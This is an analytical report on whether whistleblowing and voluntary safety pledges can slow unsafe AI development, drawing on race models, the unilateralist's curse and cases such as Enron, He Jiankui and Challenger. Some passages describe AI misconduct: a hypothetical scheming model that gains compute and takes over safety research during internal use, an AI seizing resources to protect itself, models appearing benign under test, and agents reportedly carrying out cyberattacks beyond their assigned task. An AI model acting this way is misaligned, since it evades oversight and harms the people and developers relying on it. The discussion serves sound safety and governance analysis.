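# Whistleblowing and Voluntary Safety Pledges as Ways to Slow Unsafe AI Development

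## What would it take to stop an unsafe AI from being built first?

Whistleblowing and voluntary safety pledges are two ways to hold back dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) without a new treaty or regulator. Whistleblowers are current or former insiders who disclose danger or wrongdoing to someone who might act on it, such as a manager, a government office or a newspaper. A safety pledge is a developer's voluntary public promise about how it will handle dangerous AI. Some pledges commit a company only to test its models or to report what it finds. Others, called pledges of restraint, commit it not to train, use or release a model under stated conditions.

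Frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, matter most here. The fear is that one of them will build an unfriendly AI (recent writers mostly say "misaligned"), meaning an AI more capable than people whose goals conflict with human interests. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveyed the arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of tasks, and concluded that such a system could be dangerous without malice if it were indifferent to human survival. More resources and continued existence help with almost any goal, so a capable system with an ordinary goal has reason to seize computers and protect itself, even if that harms people. The designers' good intentions may not help either. A machine built to satisfy human preferences as fully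 as possible might alter people's brains so that they want whatever is easiest to supply.

### Why the order of arrival might matter

The idea that the first very capable machine would largely determine what came next goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In a 1965 paper, which the history *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* quotes, Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that outdid people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than people can. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine, he argued, would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

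Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) treated benevolence as a design problem and set out the features that a "Friendly" AI would need. Yudkowsky (2008) then described a first-mover effect, in which the future of life from Earth depends mainly on the make-up of the first mind to cross some threshold, such as the ability to keep improving itself. He drew an analogy with humans, who ended up with all the technology even though chimpanzees were only a little way behind.

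Shulman and Armstrong (2011) made a similar argument about states, based on how much time separates the leader from the next. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, but prolonging that monopoly would have taken a great deal of money and many lives. If AI sped up its own development enough, a rival a few months behind could be many technological generations behind, and the leader could make its position permanent with far less spending and loss of life.

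Many people reject some part of this. Among the dissenters Sotala and Yampolskiy survey, Drew McDermott objected that nobody has a good example of an algorithm that can improve indefinitely, and Blay Whitby that machines will have no particular motive to act against us. Robin Hanson thought AGI might make the economy double in months, but he saw this mainly as an economic transition like the Industrial Revolution. Much of the disagreement is about speed. In what the survey calls a hard takeoff, an AGI gains effective control of the world within a few years or less, and the outcome depends almost entirely on the character of the first AGI. In a soft takeoff, people have time to notice and correct errors.

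A soft takeoff makes being first less important, but a risk remains because many AGIs would compete with one another, and those least constrained by goals such as respecting human values might win. Sotala and Yampolskiy say people often forget that making some AGIs safe is not enough. Any proposal also needs a way to ensure that most AGIs, perhaps nearly all, are either safe or unable to do much damage. So whether takeoff is slow or fast, one careful company is not a solution unless its caution spreads to the others.

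Early writers looked mostly to governments to stop an unsafe AI from being built first. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) discussed a dispute between authors who wanted regulation to slow the field and critics who expected competition between jurisdictions to undermine that regulation. Two years later, Shulman and Armstrong judged that states would gain more from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder. Inspectors can look for the rare radioactive materials and large, recognisable equipment that bombs require, but for AI research they would have to monitor skilled people and computers, very intrusively, throughout every state that signed an agreement. Punishing violations afterwards might also fail, because a state that cheated successfully could be strong enough to ignore sanctions.

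Their subject was states. A reader of the blog that posted the abstract asked in a comment whether a corporate arms race deserved consideration too, and this report is about that race. Different measures are available when the racers are companies. Staff at a company already see the people and computers that an inspector would struggle to monitor, and a company can make a promise without waiting for its government to negotiate one.

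### Disclosure, correction, delay and prevention

Someone who credits a leak or a pledge with "slowing down AI" could mean any of four quite different results.

The least demanding requirement is that a danger becomes known. If an engineer reports that a model deceived its testers, the board or the public learns of the danger, but the model is unchanged. History offers little evidence that people who learned of a grave enough danger would stop, though people tend to assume they would. Scientists on the Manhattan Project considered whether a nuclear test might set off a self-sustaining reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone. Informal calculations suggested that this was extremely improbable, and a more formal analysis after the first tests supported this. The project's leaders therefore never had to decide whether to build the bomb despite a serious chance of ending the world, so Shulman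 and Armstrong think the episode reveals relatively little about how leaders would choose. They also warn that many systems could look benevolent while they are weak and under test, and cause great harm only once they have become powerful. Insiders couldn't disclose such a danger if none of them had noticed it.

A disclosure may also lead a company to correct a practice, for example by restoring a test it had skipped or closing a security hole. That can lower the risk from the company's models, possibly by a lot, but the project continues, often on the same schedule.

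Delay means that the company trains or launches a model later than it otherwise would have. Its value depends on how people use the time. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a strategy of "differential intellectual progress", in which work on safety outpaces work on capability. A six-month delay could be worth a great deal if researchers used it to find and fix a dangerous flaw, but if all work stopped, including safety research, it would mostly just postpone the model. A pause in AI research that left chipmaking alone could also make things worse by enlarging the "hardware overhang" that Sotala and Yampolskiy describe. In an overhang, computers improve faster than AGI software, so when the software arrives there is enough cheap hardware to run thousands or millions of copies.

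Disclosure, correction and delay can each happen inside one company, but prevention means that nobody ever builds the dangerous system, so it depends on every company that could. Yudkowsky sorted strategies by how much cooperation they require. A local strategy needs only a concentrated effort by a few people, a majoritarian one needs most people to go along, and a unanimous one fails if anyone defects. He classed slowing a dangerous technology as majoritarian and difficult. He thought halting one altogether tends to need unanimity, which he considered impossible.

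### Every capable developer, for as long as the danger lasts

Unanimous restraint is hard to achieve even when each developer is likely to hold back. Suppose six developers could build a dangerous system, and each has a 0.9 probability of holding back. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all six hold back is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, roughly even odds. The table varies the other assumptions but still treats the decisions as independent.

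| Assumption | Chance that all six hold back |
|---|---|
| Each holds back with probability 0.9 | 0.53 |
| One is certain to hold back, the other five stay at 0.9 | 0.59 |
| One falls to 0.5, the other five stay at 0.9 | 0.30 |
| Each holds back with probability 0.983 | 0.90 |
| Each has a 0.9 chance of holding back in any one year, over three years | 0.15 |

Making one of the six companies perfectly trustworthy raises the overall chance of prevention by only six percentage points, while one careless company lowers it by far more. A whistleblower who stops a single reckless project, or a pledge that one company always keeps, has roughly the same six-point effect if nothing else changes. The gain is larger if that company was the least reliable of the six.

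The table includes the last row because restraint has to last until the danger passes, which would happen if researchers learned how to build such systems safely and developers used what they had learned. Shulman and Armstrong mention another possibility. If early AI systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those systems might be used to enforce safety rules and so allow slower progress on the later steps. Until one of these things happens, restraint has to hold every year, and the number of competitors is unlikely to stay at six as newcomers catch up. Race models, including one by Shulman and others whose abstract the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has posted, suggest that more competitors may also make each one less careful.

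Assuming that frontier developers decide independently is convenient but unrealistic, because they watch one another closely, hire from the same pool of people and read much of the same research. If each still has a 0.9 probability of holding back, the probability that all six do could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9, depending on how their decisions are linked.

The high figure, 0.9, applies when a single cause moves all six companies, such as a frightening accident or a law that binds everyone. They then hold back together or not at all, so the joint chance equals the individual one. The low figure, 0.4, applies when no two companies ever go ahead together. For example, if five companies stop, the sixth may see an opportunity and go ahead because the others have stopped. The six separate chances of 0.1 then add up to a 0.6 chance that one company goes ahead.

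Linkage can therefore help or hurt. It can raise the total from 0.53 to 0.9, whereas perfecting one company raises it only to 0.59. This favours disclosures that reveal a danger in methods all the developers share, and promises that several companies make together. But companies that stop together may also resume together. Some pledges contain an escape clause that lets a developer drop its promise if, for instance, a rival goes ahead. Such a clause doesn't necessarily make any company more likely to move first, but once one does, the rest are free to follow.

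However closely the six developers' decisions are linked, the chance that all of them hold back can't exceed the chance that the least careful one does. Shulman and Armstrong expected the powers with the most optimistic estimates of the risk, or the most cavalier attitude to it, to be more likely to take the lead. If the same is true of companies, the one least likely to hold back is near the front, where a failure would matter most.

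### Building a model, using it inside the company, and releasing it

A developer trains a model, may then use it internally, and may later release it to customers or the public. Stopping an unsafe AI could require the developer to refrain from any of these steps. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to exist first inside the companies, and say some may only ever be used there.

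The main reason to keep a model in-house is commercial. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour an AI company has, so a model that can do some of their work may be worth more to the company if it is used internally than if it is sold. Keeping the model in-house also prevents rivals from learning about it. In 2024, Google was already using AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code.

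An AI model used inside a company could do harm before anyone has to decide whether to release it. Stix and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario in which a company uses a new model for its own AI research without knowing that the model is scheming, that is, covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The work gives the model access to computing resources and a role in building its successors. The model may even take over some of the work of the safety researchers who were supposed to catch it. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know little about how companies use models internally, and they found no public evidence either way on whether companies run these systems with minimal scrutiny.

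Still, the scenario shows that a company could keep a promise that covers only release while an unfriendly AI did the company's research. A promise not to "deploy" a model is hardly better unless the company defines the word. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts on AI from the United States and the European Union, and found that in most of them the term could be read more broadly than public or commercial release, but only under particular interpretations. They recommend that companies extend their safety frameworks, the published documents that tie levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards, to explicitly cover internal deployment and require tests for scheming before internal use begins.

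Even if a company keeps a pledge not to release an unsafe model, the model already exists, and someone could steal it or later managers could decide to use it. Only a pledge not to train the model covers building it. That pledge is also the hardest to write well, because nobody can test a model before training begins, so the company would have to stop based on a forecast.

Internal deployment also changes who can give a warning. Customers and independent researchers regularly report faults in released models. When a model is used only inside the company, the staff who work with it may be the only people who could raise an alarm, unless the company gives an outside evaluator access.

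## Why do developers who fear the danger keep going?

Some of the people who build the most capable AI systems also warn about them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the frontier developer Anthropic, listed losing control of AI systems among the technology's serious risks. But he also wrote that not building AI gives up its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". The Indian Express, in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, quoted Sam Altman, who runs the rival developer OpenAI, agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier".

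If managers already believe that a project is dangerous, a whistleblower who warns them of the danger tells them nothing new. The managers' reason for continuing then matters more, because it affects which disclosures and promises could change their minds.

### A race in which care costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

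A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Among companies, enmity could come from the money at stake or from fear of what a rival would do with the technology.

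Every team in this model knows how likely its own choices are to cause a disaster and would rather avoid one. But a careful team that comes second has no effect on whether the winner's AI is safe, so each team is tempted to give up some safety for a better chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. They suggest that teams could reach it gradually, each reducing its precautions a little in response to the others.

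The result depends on what the teams know about each other's capability and their own. With no information, they know neither. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. With private information, each team knows only its own capability. With public information, every team knows the capability of all the teams.

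### How much safety can the leader afford?

Suppose there are two teams with public information, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can still win, but it has to make up the whole gap by taking fewer precautions. Its own safety level must be below s − D, so winning is worth slightly less than s − D to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower gains nothing by undercutting as long as

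s − D ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of D/e, or 1 if D/e exceeds 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) built a more general model of races between states and recovered the formula as a limiting case. They also worked out the follower's safety level, which is (1 − e) times the leader's.

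With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the highest safety level the leader can choose without losing the race is 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The follower could then win with a safety level just under 0.3, but letting the leader win is also worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the follower, so it has no reason to undercut the leader. At enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader can be totally safe.

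Now suppose that enmity is 0.5 and the leader raises its safety level from 0.6 to 0.7 anyway. The follower's safety level of 0.3 is now low enough to win, so the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 70%. Developers who say that stopping would only let someone worse win are describing this situation.

The table compares the chance of disaster under the three information conditions, calculated with the paper's formulas. A higher µ means capability has more influence on who wins, so a team gains less by skimping on precautions.

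| Teams | Enmity | µ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Lower enmity always reduces the danger. More teams increase it under no information and public information. With private information, more teams can reduce it when µ is high, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. At µ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

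The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues. The teams are always safest when they know nothing. Public information is often the most dangerous, because the leader cuts precautions whenever the second team is close behind. With private information, the risk is high only if the winner is weak, which means every team must be weak. In the last row of the table, however, public information is safer than private.

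### What a disclosure does to a race

By 2026 the AI race looked more like the public case than it had in 2013. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto cited revenues and benchmark scores as evidence that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominated the frontier. Unreleased models are harder for outsiders to compare, but an insider could reveal them.

Suppose two companies with an enmity of 1 both believe the leader is ahead by 0.3, and a leak shows the real lead is 0.1. The highest safety level the leader can choose without falling behind drops from 0.3 to 0.1. If the leak had shown a lead of 0.5, that level would have risen to 0.5. News about capability can therefore raise or lower safety, depending on whether the gap between the rivals turns out to be larger or smaller than they thought.

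Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the harm from public information also depends on how decisive the race is, or how reliably a small advantage leads to victory. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the highest score always wins, while Emery-Xu and colleagues allowed for luck with a decisiveness parameter, m. A team whose score is 0.1 ahead wins 52% of the time at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and 99% at m = 50. In the example they plotted, with enmity at 0.9, public information was riskier than private only when m was above about 6. In less decisive races, public information was safer, mainly because a team that can see it is far behind has little reason to take risks.

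Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War missile race. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States could not check the claim, thought it was far behind and built missiles rapidly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented this race if it had credibly shared its real capabilities. The launch of the satellite Sputnik, also in 1957, had the opposite effect, because public evidence that the two rivals were close encouraged them to race. The researchers give one case for each combination of secrecy and distance between rivals, which illustrates the model but does not test it.

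Nobody has a good measure of decisiveness in AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a technology iterates on an existing one and low when researchers are still searching for an approach that works. Frontier models might fit the first description better now than they did in 2013, which would make leaks about who is ahead riskier.

News about the danger itself can make the race safer. In the model, enmity (e) is how bad a developer considers a rival's success relative to a disaster, so e = 1 means the two are equally bad. If developers learn that a disaster would be twice as bad for them as they thought, enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, and a leader who is 0.3 ahead can adopt a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.3. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly proved that increasing the harm a disaster would do to developers never makes the race less safe and can make it safer.

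Learning that precautions work badly wouldn't have this effect. Suppose everyone learns that each safety level gives only half the chance of success they had assumed. The follower's payoffs from winning and losing both halve, so the comparison between them doesn't change. Nobody behaves differently, and the leader still chooses a safety level of 0.3, even though everyone knows the chance of disaster is now 85%.

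A whistleblower who wants to slow a race therefore does better to reveal what could go wrong, and how bad it would be, than how advanced a project is. But it is often hard to describe the danger without also revealing the progress. An engineer who reports that a model broke out of its test environment also tells rivals that the company has a model able to do so.

Some evidence suggests that news of danger changes what developers say. The Indian Express reported that Amodei's position hardened partly because OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei also cited AI's increasing role in building its successors. That is news about capability, which in the model could just as well have intensified the race.

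### How well the model fits AI companies

The most important limitation for the question of prevention is that both models assume somebody always builds the AI. Teams choose how careful to be, but they can't decide not to race. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they take entry into the race as given, and that staying out might be the best choice in a model where teams decide how much to spend. So neither model can show that prevention is impossible.

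Both basic models also have a single winner, and only the winner's precautions matter. In reality, several companies can sell similar products, and an AI from the company in second place could also cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues extended their model so that the loser's precautions count too, and the risk went up, at least where rivals dislike losing. Each side takes less care because it gets less of the benefit. With no information, maximum enmity and equal responsibility, the safety level falls by half unless it was already at its cap.

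The tradeoff between safety and speed is fixed at one for one, which may be too pessimistic, since an AI model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell. If each unit of safety reduces speed by only half a unit, the follower has to give up twice as much safety to close the same gap, and the leader can maintain a safety level of 2D/e. With D = 0.3 and enmity of 1, that level is 0.6 instead of 0.3. Safety methods that slow development less could therefore help as much as doubling the lead.

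But some precautions do slow developers down, especially long testing or a decision not to train. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that companies will be reluctant to limit performance because they fear falling behind. It cites the Boeing 737 Max, whose limitations Boeing hid under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

The follower may also be more patient than in the one-shot race. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to reduce its risks. They found that the follower doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, provided the rivals are only moderately hostile or the follower isn't very capable. A developer therefore has less excuse for cutting corners when its rival is far behind.

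### Why one optimist is enough

The race model also assumes that every team agrees about the danger. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, looked at people who are not rivals and want only the common good, but disagree about what would serve it.

Bostrom and colleagues model a problem they call the unilateralist's curse, in which several agents could each take an action alone. Each agent estimates the action's value, with an independent random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. The action therefore happens whenever the most optimistic agent thinks it is worthwhile, even if the average estimate is correct and negative.

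Suppose that building a particular AI has a true value of −1, and that errors in estimating it have a standard deviation of 1. A single developer would wrongly think the project worthwhile about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one does so is about 50% with four developers and 65% with six. None of these developers is greedy or hostile, so removing all enmity from the race wouldn't be enough to stop the AI from being built.

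Frontier developers' errors, like their decisions, are not independent, so the true figure for six developers is probably lower. If all six made exactly the same error, the figure would fall back to 16%. In that case, no developer could discover its error by comparing its estimate with the others.

A developer that understands the curse should ask why no one else is willing to go ahead. The most likely reason may be that it has made the largest mistake. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how cautious agents should be in one example, where the action is as likely to be good as bad before anyone examines it. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate of the action's value is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. They also suggest sharing evidence, following existing rules or holding a majority vote. These all require developers to accept a decision they disagree with,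 even though each may have a financial stake in the outcome.

The curse also applies to leaks. If fifty employees could each disclose a document, the one who leaks it is likely to be the one who most overrates the benefit. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of *The Progressive*, a magazine whose staff pieced together how the hydrogen bomb worked and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

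They also concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. Most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues presumably thought that the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, should stay secret, so a vote among them would have stopped the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. They reply that successful dissent may be easier to remember than failed dissent, and that strong pressures to conform may have kept unilateral action rare enough for the curse to do some good.

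That reply distinguishes between two kinds of unilateral action in AI. An employee who might leak risks losing their job, which offsets some of the bias towards acting. Customers and investors reward a developer for going ahead with a dangerous system, which makes the bias worse. So the unilateralist's curse is a better argument for restraining developers than for silencing their staff.

### "If we stop, someone less careful wins"

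Developers who fear the danger and continue anyway usually rely on some version of this argument. Written out, it needs four premises:

1. If we stop, someone else will build it.
2. They will be less careful than we are.
3. Our extra care will be enough to change the outcome.
4. Our staying in the race doesn't make everyone less careful.

Amodei's remark about authoritarian powers is a version of the claim that someone else will build the technology anyway. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation and money determine which technologies companies pursue. If Alberto is right that two companies dominate, "someone else" mainly means the other company. Both chief executives say they want to slow down, so the problem would be getting the two companies to agree, at least for a while.

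Governments make it harder for developers to slow down. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's leader Xi Jinping dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook". But even if someone else would eventually build the same AI, they might build it later. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to make models safer. How much time one company would add by stopping depends on how far ahead it is, and a later section covers measurements of those leads.

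Anthropic was created partly because its founders believed a rival was less careful. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that they left their previous company, OpenAI, because they felt its leadership wasn't taking the dangers seriously. But every developer can believe its rivals are less careful, and each has a financial reason to believe it. Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead in the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Quartz noted that Amodei had described the trillions of dollars at stake as a "trap".

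In the race model, a team can want to win even when its rival is more careful. At enmity of 0.5, a team would rather win at any safety level above 0.3 than let a rival win at 0.6. Such a team could say it feared a careless rival when it really objected to losing. A team's care can also depend on its rival's. When Emery-Xu and colleagues varied how much each state minded a disaster, a cautious state chose a lower safety level against a careless state than against another cautious one.

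The case for a careful developer to keep going also depends on whether extra care works. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI, including how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what it is doing and whether they are willing to hold it back. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe, a careful developer may just reach the same disaster more slowly.

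Amodei's own account also contains a tension. Amodei writes in Part 2 that how developers build AI matters enormously "in a world with a sizable number of actors" able to build it. But in that world, one company's care isn't enough unless it spreads to the others or the company's AI can protect people from everyone else's.

The claim that staying in the race does no harm is the weakest of the four in the model. Suppose a leader is 0.6 ahead, with enmity of 1, and can maintain a safety level of 0.6. A new company joins out of concern for safety and comes within 0.2 of the leader. The leader can now maintain a safety level of only 0.2, however sincere the newcomer is. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* describes a related problem, in which one side's reasonable hedging looks like aggression to another.

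Anthropic's answer is what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which a company shows that careful development can succeed commercially and others copy it. In the model, that would mean reducing enmity or how much safety slows a company down, and either could outweigh the harm of an extra competitor. There is some evidence of copying. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that when Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, Altman said that OpenAI would do so too. But a company gives up much less by promising to be checked than by promising to stop. Amodei conceded that competing on safety hadn't been enough when he called for a slowdown.

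Even if all four premises are true, they justify staying ahead of less careful rivals, not developing as fast as possible. A leader can use some of its lead to take precautions and still stay ahead, and Amodei's proposal to slow down while keeping China from overtaking is an attempt to do this. Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, endorsed the proposal but said research itself was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India. He suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. They would still be racing to build those capabilities and could use them internally immediately.

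## How often do warnings from inside stop a dangerous project?

The rate is unknown because nobody records every warning that insiders raise. Research on fraud and workplace safety suggests that insiders reveal a good deal of wrongdoing and that companies often change their behaviour afterwards, but cases where an insider stopped a project before it did harm are much harder to find. All of this evidence comes from outside AI, and some of it applies poorly to AI companies.

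### Six steps from knowing to stopping

Before a warning can stop a project, someone has to know the relevant facts, recognise that they point to a danger, and speak up. Someone else has to believe the warning. It must then reach a person with the power to stop the work while there is still time to stop it.

The chances multiply as they do for six developers who must all hold back, except that the chance at each step assumes the warning has passed the earlier ones. If the chance is 0.9 at every step, the warning succeeds 53% of the time. At 0.8 it succeeds 26% of the time, and at 0.7 it succeeds 12% of the time. If five steps have a chance of 0.9 and the other has a chance of 0.1, the warning succeeds only 6% of the time.

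Having more insiders makes a warning more likely, but it may not make a manager more likely to act on it. If 20 people know about a danger and each has an independent 5% chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one does is 64%. The true chance could be far lower, because people who work together tend to have the same reasons for keeping quiet. And if all 20 report to the same manager, who doesn't believe them, 20 warnings may do no better than one.

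### Who finds out, and who recognises a danger

Employees learn about wrongdoing through their ordinary work, whereas most outsiders have to look for it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, using about 800 news articles per case to identify who first brought each one to light. Employees did so in 17% of cases, the media and industry regulators in 13% each, auditors in 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, in 7%.

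Dyck and colleagues were strict about whom they credited with exposing a fraud. Sherron Watkins is widely known as the whistleblower at the energy company Enron, but they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* because the scandal was already breaking when she came forward. They may also have missed employees who secretly tipped off a journalist or a regulator, so the 17% figure could be too low.

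The same three economists later used the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, to estimate how much fraud goes undetected. From late 2001, Andersen's other clients, about a fifth of large American public companies, had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors examined them closely. The economists assumed that fraud had been equally common at these companies and at others. If so, dividing the rate at which fraud surfaced under ordinary scrutiny by the rate under intense scrutiny gives the share that is normally detected. Their best estimate was about a third, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. The true share could be lower, since some fraud stays hidden even under intense scrutiny.

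Together, the two results imply that about 33 of every 100 frauds come to light, and that employees are the first to reveal about six. These figures are rough because the samples and definitions differ. Still, they suggest that insiders are among the best sources of information about corporate fraud, but that they don't reveal most of it.

People close to wrongdoing don't always recognise it. Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers’ Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, interviewed 26 people who had helped bring 17 successful fraud cases against drug companies. Of these people, 22 had worked for the company they accused. The trigger for 16 of those 22 was a change of job, as ten had just joined the company and six had been promoted. Their longer-serving colleagues may have seen the same conduct and stopped finding it strange. If so, an AI company's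 newest safety staff might be the most likely to notice that something is wrong, though they would also have the least standing to say so.

### What speaking costs, and what rewards change

Dyck and colleagues found that the whistleblower's name was withheld in 45% of the cases that employees revealed. Of the employees who gave their names, 82% said that their employer had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. The drug company insiders fared similarly. Eighteen of the 22 told Kesselheim and colleagues that the company had put pressure on them, and only two still worked in the industry after the settlement. At least eight described the financial consequences as devastating, even though all 26 whistleblowers in the study received a share of the settlement.

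Financial rewards seem to bring more whistleblowers forward. The False Claims Act, an American law, lets a person sue on the government's behalf when it has been defrauded, and keep 15 to 30% of the money recovered. Healthcare companies get much of their revenue from government programmes, so their employees are more likely to qualify for these rewards. Dyck and colleagues found that employees revealed 41% of frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries, and the gap remained when they controlled for other differences between industries.

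All 26 whistleblowers interviewed by Kesselheim and colleagues said that money had not motivated them, and only six had set out to sue on the government's behalf. People may play down a motive that makes them look greedy. But rewards can also work indirectly, by giving lawyers a reason to take a case for a share of the proceeds. Some of the 26 first went to a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, and ended up filing this kind of suit.

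### Scientists who knew about the gene-edited babies

People sometimes stay silent for reasons other than fear of losing their jobs. In 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, China, started a pregnancy with gene-edited embryos, and twin girls were born that autumn. They were the first known people whose genes a scientist had edited before birth. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV by disabling a gene called CCR5.

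Several scientists in the United States, none of whom worked for He Jiankui, had known something of this in advance. Matthew Porteus of Stanford University said that He told him in February 2018 that he had ethics approval for the work. Porteus told him it was a bad idea and thought he had got through to him. In April, He emailed the Nobel laureate Craig Mello that a woman was pregnant. In emails the Associated Press later obtained, Mello objected to the risk to the child and asked not to be kept informed. Stephen Quake, who had once had He in his Stanford laboratory, also knew of the plans. Stanford later cleared its researchers of misconduct and said they had raised serious concerns with He. None of these scientists is known to have alerted the Chinese authorities or the public before the births.

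Scientific norms at the time were clear that nobody should yet start a pregnancy with a genetically altered embryo. Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited it. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit called it irresponsible to proceed until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that it was appropriate. A 2017 report from the US National Academies was more permissive and accepted that clinical trials might one day be justified for serious diseases, under strict oversight. But none of these documents specified where a scientist abroad could report a violation. An expert committee of the World Health Organization did not recommend a confidential reporting system until 2021.

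The world found out about the trial in November 2018, after *MIT Technology Review* discovered it in a public registry. Within days the Chinese government ordered He Jiankui to stop, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. The people who could stop the work were willing to do so, but the information hadn't reached them in time. A warning in February might have prevented the twins' birth. By April it would have been too late for the twins, but a warning might still have prevented a second pregnancy, from which a third child was born in 2019.

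Disapproving privately probably seemed reasonable to people who assumed that He would listen, or that someone closer to the work was responsible for stopping him. Researchers at rival AI companies who hear about a dangerous experiment through friends could easily reason the same way.

### The night before the Challenger launch

Engineers who tried to postpone the launch of the space shuttle Challenger raised their concerns while there was still time to stop it. At about 2:30 pm on 27 January 1986, Robert Ebeling called together colleagues at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets. Temperatures were forecast to be far below freezing the next morning. Ebeling and the others worried that the cold would keep the rubber seals in the booster joints, called O-rings, from holding in hot gas. Ebeling told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident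 that they were "way below" the temperatures for which they had data.

The first conference call with managers from the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, began at 5:45 pm. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager there, thought Thiokol was recommending a delay and advised telling Arnold Aldrich, who ran the whole shuttle programme. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions that needed looking into. Reinartz confirmed to the commission that he had decided not to raise the matter with Aldrich.

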